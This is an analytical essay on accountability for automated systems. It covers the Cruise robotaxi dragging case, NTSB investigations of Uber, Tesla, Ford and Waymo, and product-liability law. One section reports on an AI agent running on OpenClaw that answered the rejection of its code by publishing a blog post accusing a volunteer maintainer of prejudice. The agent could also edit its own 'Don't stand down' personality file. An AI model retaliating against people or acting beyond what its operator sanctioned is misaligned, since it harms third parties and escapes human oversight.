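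The developer has to describe in its safety framework how it has allocated responsibilities, so a regulator knows in advance whom to ask if something goes wrong. Measure 8.2 also requires the developer to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, a risk owner could easily become one of Elish's moral crumple zones, held responsible for a harm they had no means of preventing.

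### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

A company can have excellent records and still fail to give an account of what happened. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath it. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

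Tracing this to a design decision was fairly easy. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, and in November it recalled 950 of them to change the software. The company's leaders and more than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the next morning, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which followed an investigation for Cruise.

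Yet Cruise's first explanations to regulators and the public left out the dragging and focused on the other driver, as OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports. In meetings with officials, staff meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". A poor internet connection kept freezing the video, but staff didn't mention what the officials had probably missed. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise sent regulators the video over the following weeks and showed journalists an incomplete version.

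Quinn Emanuel concluded that nobody had meant to mislead the regulators. It blamed failed leadership, poor internal processes and mistakes in judgment, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). This may be right about the meetings, although Cruise was paying for the investigation. But a bad connection doesn't explain why Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

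The consequences came from several directions:

- In October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.
- The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, ordered the company to explain itself. Cruise made a settlement offer in January 2024 and eventually paid $112,500.
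- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine as part of its deferred prosecution agreement.

The chief executive had resigned in November 2023, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives the following month. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi service. It cited the cost of expanding and growing competition, so the omission was probably not the only cause of the closure. The fines, about $2.1 million in total, can hardly have mattered to an owner that had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits was far more serious, because Cruise could no longer run its business in its home city.

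All three fines were for what Cruise had told officials, not for how it had programmed the car. The case is awkward for the traceability view because, although Cruise found and corrected the fault within weeks, regulators needed the power to impose sanctions before they could rely on the company's account. But this doesn't show that anyone had to be punished for the dragging itself.

### An agent with no visible owner

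Regulators knew that the taxi belonged to Cruise, but when Scott Shambaugh was targeted in February 2026, he did not know whom he was dealing with. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the changes to be involved in any new code, as he explains in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, proposed a small improvement to the library. It ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets people set up agents on their own computers. Willison (2026) describes how Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI, and got a reply linking to a blog post that accused him of prejudice.

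The operator stayed silent for six days and then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives the operator's account. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it.

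Nearly every record in the table was missing. Outsiders could read only the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A file describing the agent's personality included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", but the agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when those lines had appeared. The operator mentioned no tests or risk assessment, and nobody had approved the post. Shambaugh could therefore only estimate what had happened. He gave a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI.

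If the operator's account is true, though, one design decision is clear: a person let an agent publish anything it wrote about strangers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes *proximal* reasons, which are close to a particular action, such as the intention to send this draft. The operator apparently had no such intention about the post, only a general wish to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. That may reduce the blame for the attack, but the decision to leave the agent unsupervised is no harder to trace. Outsiders were missing the name of the person who made it.

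Nguyen and colleagues used the case to illustrate *constitutive unaccountability*, their term for arrangements that make accountability unachievable. They used 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to derive 20 questions, each about a condition that can have this effect. They then answered the questions for OpenClaw, using its documentation, Shambaugh's account and a security analysis, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. For example, OpenClaw had hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaimed all liability. The three conditions they did not find were profit pressure, people deferring to the machine's judgment, and claims that AI is too complex to govern.

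They also point out that the agent had a human-sounding identity while the human behind it was invisible, so people had nobody else to hold responsible. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw supported the agent, mostly where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his own account.

The score of 17 out of 20 is less bad than it sounds because some of the questions, such as whether the agent is a legal person, would get the same answer for any AI agent. The more important weakness is that the study relied on public documents. GitHub and the model companies may well have had account or payment details that a court could have ordered them to hand over. The study found no sign that anyone tried to get these details, so the case doesn't establish that the operator was impossible to find.

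Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by placing the conditions on a scale, from those that existing measures can fix to those that no arrangement can, such as an AI system's inability to experience punishment. An anonymous operator is much nearer the fixable end, because a rule requiring every agent's account to be registered to a person would provide the missing name. This is essentially what Arbel and colleagues mean by thin identification.

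Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so there would still be a public record of what it had done.

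## What crash investigations find without assigning blame

Scott Shambaugh had to investigate the agent that attacked him more or less alone. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency founded in 1967, investigates some serious transport accidents. It works out what happened, names a *probable cause* and recommends changes. It can't fine a company, withdraw a permit or order a recall, so its record is a fair test of how much tracing can achieve without punishment.

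NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that, under federal regulations, the agency's investigations have "no formal issues and no adverse parties" and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. A statute also keeps every part of an NTSB report out of lawsuits for damages over the accident. Engineers may speak more freely if a victim's lawyer cannot read the board's conclusions to a jury. The statute does not cover criminal trials, however, and courts generally admit the separate factual reports by individual investigators, which contain measurements but no conclusions about cause. A family can therefore learn from these reports what a car recorded and generally use that information in a lawsuit.

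The NTSB depends on companies for much of its evidence. It usually makes the manufacturer a *party* to the investigation, so the company's engineers supply data and technical help while its lawyers stay out. The NTSB can also issue subpoenas, so this cooperation is not entirely voluntary. The board votes on the probable cause and addresses recommendations to particular companies and agencies. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to recommendations within 90 days but may reject them, and companies don't have to reply. The NTSB can only grade the response, with labels such as "Closed—Unacceptable Action", and publish the grade.

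### The last six seconds in Tempe

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. A Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system hit and killed her. A backup operator was in the driver's seat. The car's radar had detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

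| Seconds before impact | What happened | Decision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Uber made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label switches between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Each new label discards the record of where she has been |
| 1.5 | The software labels her "other" and plans to steer around her | It treats unidentified objects as stationary |
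| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency | It holds back the brakes for one second in case of a false alarm |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | It does not brake hard just to soften a crash |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph | Uber relied on one person, whom it rarely checked |

The changing labels were the most serious problem. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. A few positions in a row would have shown that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's path. But whenever her label changed, the software dropped her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

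Uber's software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only if it kept the same label for long enough. Yet Uber knew that people crossed there and in other places without crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and some operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators for such crossings on a closed course with motorised dummies.

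Uber had a better reason for the one-second delay. It worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently, and other drivers had already rear-ended its test cars in 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents. The operator was supposed to act if the danger was real, but the software didn't warn her when the delay began, so the plan worked only if she had already seen the danger herself.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that the delay mattered less than Uber's limits on the brakes. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 73 feet from Herzberg. To stop in that distance, it had to slow at about 0.85 *g*, where 1 *g* is the acceleration of a falling object. Uber had capped the software's braking at 0.71 *g*, although Tempe police calculated that the car could manage 0.92 *g* on that road. Uber had also limited how quickly the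 braking could build up. If the software had braked at once, as hard as these limits allowed, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later removed the delay and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph, ignoring any lag in the brakes, and she would have had a much better chance of surviving.

The car also had a Volvo system that warned the driver of a collision, braked automatically, and could recognise pedestrians. Uber switched this system off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between conflicting braking commands.

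Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, varying Herzberg's speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions, often only because it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which command should take priority. Both systems were running together within nine months, so the technical problems could have been solved before the crash.

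### One operator and an unwatched camera

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Drivers now had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet, and they no longer had a colleague in the car who might notice if they looked at something else.

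During the fatal trip, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for about a third of the time that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road on the previous lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked up about one second before the impact.

Uber had a camera pointing at the operator the whole time, but its managers looked at recordings only occasionally, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year, and dismissed nine of them. This operator had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, and NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her videos before the crash.

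The operator had enough time to prevent Herzberg's death. Police repeated the drive at night with an officer standing in for Herzberg, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. Herzberg appears in the car's own video only two seconds before the impact, but investigators at the site found that the road was much better lit than it looked in the video. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

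The board voted 3–0 that the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system was the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of precautions against inattention, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also its safety manager. The other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced.

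The NTSB does not assign fault, but people read its findings as if it did. Insurance Journal, for example, ran the headline *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*. The article quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. His description sounds rather different from a finding that the operator caused the collision and Uber merely contributed.

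The board could have ranked the causes differently on the same evidence. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's brakes would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The NTSB itself described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails, and said that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. If so, the more useful cause to name was Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised person, because Uber could change that decision but not human attention. The best defence of the board's ranking is that streaming a television show goes well beyond letting one's mind wander, and it broke a rule that Uber had taught in training.

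### What Uber changed and whom prosecutors charged

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, keeping to 25 mph. The table shows how closely the changes matched the faults.

| Fault | Change |
|---|---|
| New labels discarded Herzberg's earlier positions | The software keeps an object's history when its label changes |
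| No provision for crossing away from a crosswalk | The software treats jaywalking as a possible goal |
| One second without braking, and no hard braking to soften a crash | The software brakes at once, even if it can only soften the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Volvo's system stays on |
| One operator, rarely checked | Two operators, with a camera that alerts the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away |
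| No safety department | A separate department under an experienced safety manager |

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with newer software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. Uber was testing its own repair on a single well-known crash, so a good result was likely, but it does show that these particular faults could be corrected.

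This is largely a success for the traceability view. Uber could stop the software from discarding people's earlier positions without anyone having to prove that an engineer deserved punishment. However, Uber made nearly all of these changes before the NTSB published its report in November 2019. Investigators had told the company about problems as they found them, and the final report's only recommendation to Uber was to finish introducing its new safety management system. Uber also had other reasons to act. Arizona's governor suspended its testing there eight days after the crash, and another death would probably have ended the programme.

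In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable for Herzberg's death. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the death.

So the operator took the blame, Uber paid, and Uber's engineers made the car safer. Vasquez had far more control over the outcome than the operators at Three Mile Island, since she could have put her phone away. But she was still the closest thing to a moral crumple zone in this case, because no one was charged for removing the second operator or switching off Volvo's automatic braking. Her conviction can't have improved Uber's test cars, since Uber had sold its self-driving division more than two years earlier.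 At most, it may have warned other backup operators.

The NTSB had less success with the public agencies. It urged NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated cars, and to evaluate what it received. These assessments were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB also wanted Arizona to make companies apply for permission with a plan for managing inattentive operators. It noted that the state still had no such process at the time of the report, 20 months after the death. Jennifer Homendy, then a member of the board, accused NHTSA of putting technology ahead of saving lives. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes, but the NTSB had wanted someone to check their plans before a crash happened.

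### Tesla's silence and the recall

Uber cooperated with the NTSB from the start. Tesla was not required to follow the agency's recommendations and chose not to.

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, monitored drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. It was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB concluded that Tesla's design had allowed the driver to rely too much on the system.

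In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six manufacturers, including Tesla, stop drivers from using driver-assistance systems in conditions the systems were not designed for, and find better ways to detect inattention. Every manufacturer except Tesla replied.

In March 2018, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who died, had probably been playing a game on his phone. Tesla published its own account of the crash during the investigation, and the NTSB removed the company as a party. Insurance Journal reports that Elon Musk hung up on Sumwalt, who later praised Uber's chief executive for not doing the same.

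The board named both Autopilot's steering and the driver's distraction in the probable cause of the Mountain View crash, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor. This was a more balanced account of a failure shared by a person and a machine than the Tempe finding. At the board's February 2020 meeting, Sumwalt pointed out that Tesla had gone 881 days without answering the earlier recommendations. In October 2021 Homendy, by then the NTSB's head, wrote to Musk that the agency was still waiting. Tesla had changed Autopilot in the meantime, for example by using a camera inside the car to watch drivers, but it had never told the NTSB whether or how it would meet the recommendations.

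US law requires a manufacturer that knows of a safety defect to report it, tell owners and repair it for free. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can order a recall and seek penalties in court. For software, a recall usually means an update that the car downloads.

NHTSA closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. After Mountain View, the NTSB asked NHTSA to look at Autopilot again, and in August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. The company did not accept NHTSA's analysis, but it sent out an update that made warnings more prominent and suspended drivers' access to Autopilot's steering if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

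The NTSB had therefore identified the problem, and roughly the right remedy, more than six years before the recall. During its investigation, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. Introducing better monitoring sooner would probably have prevented some of these deaths, but nobody can say how many.

The recall was not a complete success either. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot's steering on roads it was not designed for, although the NTSB had objected to this in 2017. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem, because crashes had continued after the update. Still, Tesla could not ignore NHTSA for years without legal consequences, the way it could ignore the NTSB.

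### Ford's cars and their missing data

The NTSB's most recent major investigation of driver assistance involved two Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Both were using BlueCruise, which allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) describes how both cars, travelling at more than 70 mph at night, hit stopped vehicles on a highway without the car or the driver braking. The first crash, in San Antonio in February 2024, killed one person, and the second, in Philadelphia eight days later, killed two.

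The board again named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone, and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

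But investigators also traced the crashes to several of Ford's decisions:

- Above 65 mph, Ford designed the car's cruise control not to slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never seen moving. Ford was worried about false alarms, as Uber had been. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.
- A camera warned drivers who looked away from the road for five seconds without a break. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could look away again and again without a warning. At the speed of the San Antonio car, five seconds is about 550 feet.
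- The camera could not reliably tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it.
- Drivers could set the automatic speed control to as much as 20 mph over the limit, and could switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was on.

The emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate. The NTSB thinks the system probably could not handle stopped vehicles at night when the cars were traveling that fast. Changing that setting would therefore not have saved these three people, although slower driving in the work zone might have.

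Ford had also made some better decisions. It allowed hands-free driving only on mapped highways with separate entrances and exits, and it checked drivers' attention by tracking their eyes instead of relying on the steering wheel. After Williston, the NTSB had recommended similar safeguards to other manufacturers, but not to Ford, which did not yet sell cars with this kind of automation. This is some of the best evidence that a recommendation can spread through an industry voluntarily, though Ford may have had its own reasons for both choices.

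These crashes were much harder to trace than the one in Tempe, where Uber's test car had recorded almost everything. In San Antonio, the module meant to save BlueCruise data failed to record the crash, and the data that the car sent to Ford stopped five and a half minutes before it. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds. The investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from one of its suppliers to read the available data. Without Ford's support, neither they nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

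Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it. The cars could send data to Ford, but the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

This also makes NHTSA's crash statistics hard to interpret. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving driver assistance, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Tesla may have more of these crashes, since its cars and customers differ from other companies', but it also learns of most of them automatically. A manufacturer without automatic reporting can look safer because it doesn't hear about its crashes. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, and recommended that NHTSA require new cars with these systems to notify their manufacturers of crashes.

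The NTSB had made similar recommendations before. In 2017, after the Williston crash, it asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to decide what data automated systems should record and to make manufacturers record them. Neither did so. In 2026 the NTSB graded the agencies' action unacceptable and replaced these recommendations with a new one. A 2024 federal rule requires crash recorders to save 20 seconds of data instead of five, but it does not require them to save whether driver assistance was on. Ford recorded its data voluntarily. A company that saved nothing about its driver-assistance system would not have broken any rule on crash recorders, and it would have been much harder to investigate.

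Good records can also protect a manufacturer. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother inside. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggested that the self-driving software was not to blame. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the authorities charged the driver with manslaughter. Without the car's data, the driver and Tesla could each have blamed the other. Such data do not always clear the manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury held Tesla partly responsible for a death even though the driver had been pressing the accelerator.

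### Checking whether a repair worked

The traceability view requires a company to correct its design, but someone has to find out whether the correction works. This is now an issue for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software and said it had finished installing a corrected version on 17 November. The NTSB opened an investigation into the Austin incidents in January 2026.

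In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the fix was in place (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

These figures don't prove that the fix failed. The period after it was much longer, and people who have heard about a problem are more likely to report it. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per thousand stopped buses the cars met, before and after the update. Probably only Waymo has the data to calculate this.

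Still, Waymo's cars went on passing school buses after the company had identified a fault in its software, announced it publicly and installed a correction. This came to light without anyone having to be hurt, and Waymo can fix it without anyone going to prison. But if the fix proves inadequate, NHTSA can require another one, whereas the NTSB can only recommend one.

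## How product liability judges a design decision

A recall can prevent further injuries, but it doesn't compensate people the car has already injured. They usually have to sue. *Product liability* is the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. Injured people can win without proving that anyone at the company deserves blame, but they must prove that the product was defective.

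### Three kinds of defect

The details vary between US states. Most courts recognise three kinds of defect, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, defined in 1998:

- A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's own plan. One car leaves the factory with a cracked brake line, for example, while the others are sound. The manufacturer is liable even if it took every possible care.
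- A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan, so every unit has it.
- A *warning defect* is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger or how to avoid it.

Software rarely has a manufacturing defect, because every copy of a version is the same. In the driverless-car example, the whole fleet had the same trouble on dark roads. A learned system also has no blueprint that specifies how it should classify each object. A lawyer could argue that software that misses a pedestrian departs from its makers' intentions, as a cracked brake line does, but would have little to measure the departure against. Most lawsuits about AI therefore concern its design or its warnings.

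### Two tests for a design

An inspector can compare a cracked brake line with the blueprint. When the blueprint itself is the problem, courts have two other standards for judging it.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a foreseeable way. The test works well for simple failures that people can judge without an engineer's help. They know a kettle should not explode, and most people would expect a driverless car to notice a woman crossing the road. The test works less well for new technology, about which people may have no settled expectations. Their expectations may also come from advertising, so a company that exaggerates what its product can do may face a stricter standard in court.

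Under the *risk-utility test*, the jury compares the design with one the company could have used instead. The injured person usually has to describe a *reasonable alternative design* and show that it would have reduced the danger and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Juries seldom get exact figures, but suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars without a $50 camera that detects inattentive drivers, and the camera would have saved eight lives. The cameras would have cost $50 million. US transport officials value a life at roughly $13 million, so saving eight lives would have been worth about $104 million, and the company should have fitted the cameras. If they would have saved only two lives, or if false alarms would have caused other crashes, the company could reasonably have left them out.

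When a court looks for an alternative design, it judges the design decision itself. The pedestrian's family would have to identify something the company could have done differently, but not find the engineer or manager responsible or show what that person was thinking. Good records would help them a great deal. For example, a memo cancelling a winter of night-time recording would show that the alternative was available and how much the company saved by rejecting it.

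The family could propose a better neural network as the alternative, but they could also propose keeping the cars off unlit roads, adding another sensor or delaying the release. A restriction is the easiest to prove, because the family can show without retraining a model that it would have prevented the collision by keeping the car off the road.

Critics have long complained that the risk-utility test is negligence under another name. The two are close, especially where courts consider only what people knew when the company made the product. But juries applying the risk-utility test judge the product rather than the conduct of the people who built it. A team of careful engineers who overlooked a feasible safer design could therefore be liable under the test even if a jury would not find them negligent.

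### Whether a chatbot is a product

These tests apply only to products. Nobody disputes that a car, including its software, is a product, but American courts have been reluctant to treat information as one. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the contents of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* were not a product, in the case of two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court suggested, however, that software that fails to do its job might be a product. In 2020 another appeals court declined to treat a program that helped judges decide whom to release before trial as a product, partly because the program provided information and guidance.

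Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on an app called Character.AI. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

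The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A tendency to agree with whatever a distressed user says is harder to classify, because it comes from the developer's training choices but consists entirely of words. If courts treated all such tendencies as ideas, they would exempt many of the most important design decisions from product liability.

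Congress could settle the question. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information. Both bills were still in committee at the end of 2025. Some states have acted on their own. California, for example, now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

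### The crash on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the fullest American test so far of how these rules apply to automated driving. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit, two-lane rural road that ends at a T-junction. McGee was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died, and he was seriously injured.

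McGee admitted fault at once, telling police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Autopilot's cruise control would have kept the car to 45 mph on that road, but he was overriding it with the accelerator. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message had warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

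*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the case against Tesla. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car didn't sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes. Tesla also had plenty of evidence that McGee misused the system. When a driver ignored repeated warnings to pay attention, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and switched off. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on that trip. He could get Autopilot back by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive.

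In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let a jury decide whether Tesla's design and warnings were defective. She did not think McGee's confession settled the matter. She noted his testimony that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

### Three features Tesla left out

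The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, argued that three missing features made the car defective.

| Missing feature | Evidence for the plaintiffs | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads | Tesla's own expert said the company could have added one, and General Motors already had | McGee could have sped and dropped his phone without Autopilot |
| Better checks on the driver's attention | Sensors in the steering wheel detected his hand but not that he was looking at the floor | Cameras that watch the driver were not standard in 2019 |
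| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | The car detected the Tahoe | No car on sale in 2019 could have done this |

The third argument is the weakest. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, points out that cars designed to brake for objects beside the road would brake for more phantom threats, and that the car behind might then hit them. Uber and Ford limited their cars' braking for similar reasons. Even one of the plaintiffs' experts, the crash investigator Alan Moore, did not conclude that the emergency brakes should have come on.

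The first argument is better, because the alternative was cheap and Tesla's manual described the limit. The court's order also mentions Ford's BlueCruise as a system with such a limit, but Ford did not start selling it until 2021, so General Motors was the only real precedent. Tesla replied that General Motors needed the limit because its system let drivers take their hands off the wheel. But the limit would still have been useful on Card Sound Road, because a driver who has to steer has a much stronger reason not to reach for the floor.

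The best evidence that a different design would have prevented the crash is the strikeout McGee had already received on that trip. If a strikeout had locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the day, the car would not have been steering itself when he dropped the phone. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, thought the changes Tesla made in its 2023 recall would probably have had this effect. She admitted she could not be certain he would have left his phone alone without Autopilot, but a civil plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

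Tesla stresses that in its tests, none of the most advanced cars of 2019 could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. This answers the argument about braking, but a car that had refused to switch Autopilot back on would not have had to rely on exceptional brakes to avoid the crash.

The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. Tesla said in a 2016 commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In 2017 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that owners would be able to sleep in their cars within about two years. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks, and he did not think that Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. This would seriously weaken a negligent-misrepresentation claim, but it matters less under the consumer-expectation test, which concerns what an ordinary consumer would expect.

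McGee's own expectations were contradictory. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and would not stop at a stop sign, but he believed it would not let him hit a parked car. Other owners were confused too. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. In a large fleet, 7% is a lot of drivers, though Tesla could fairly say that the other 93% had understood.

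The claim about warnings was harder for the plaintiffs. Each time drivers turned on the steering feature, they were told to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla also argued that McGee had never read the manual, so better wording in it could not have helped. Bloom let the claim go ahead partly because the manual was on the car's touchscreen, where drivers might have had trouble finding the risks. One reason to prefer design changes to warnings is that blocking the feature on unsuitable roads works even when drivers read nothing.

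### The missing crash data

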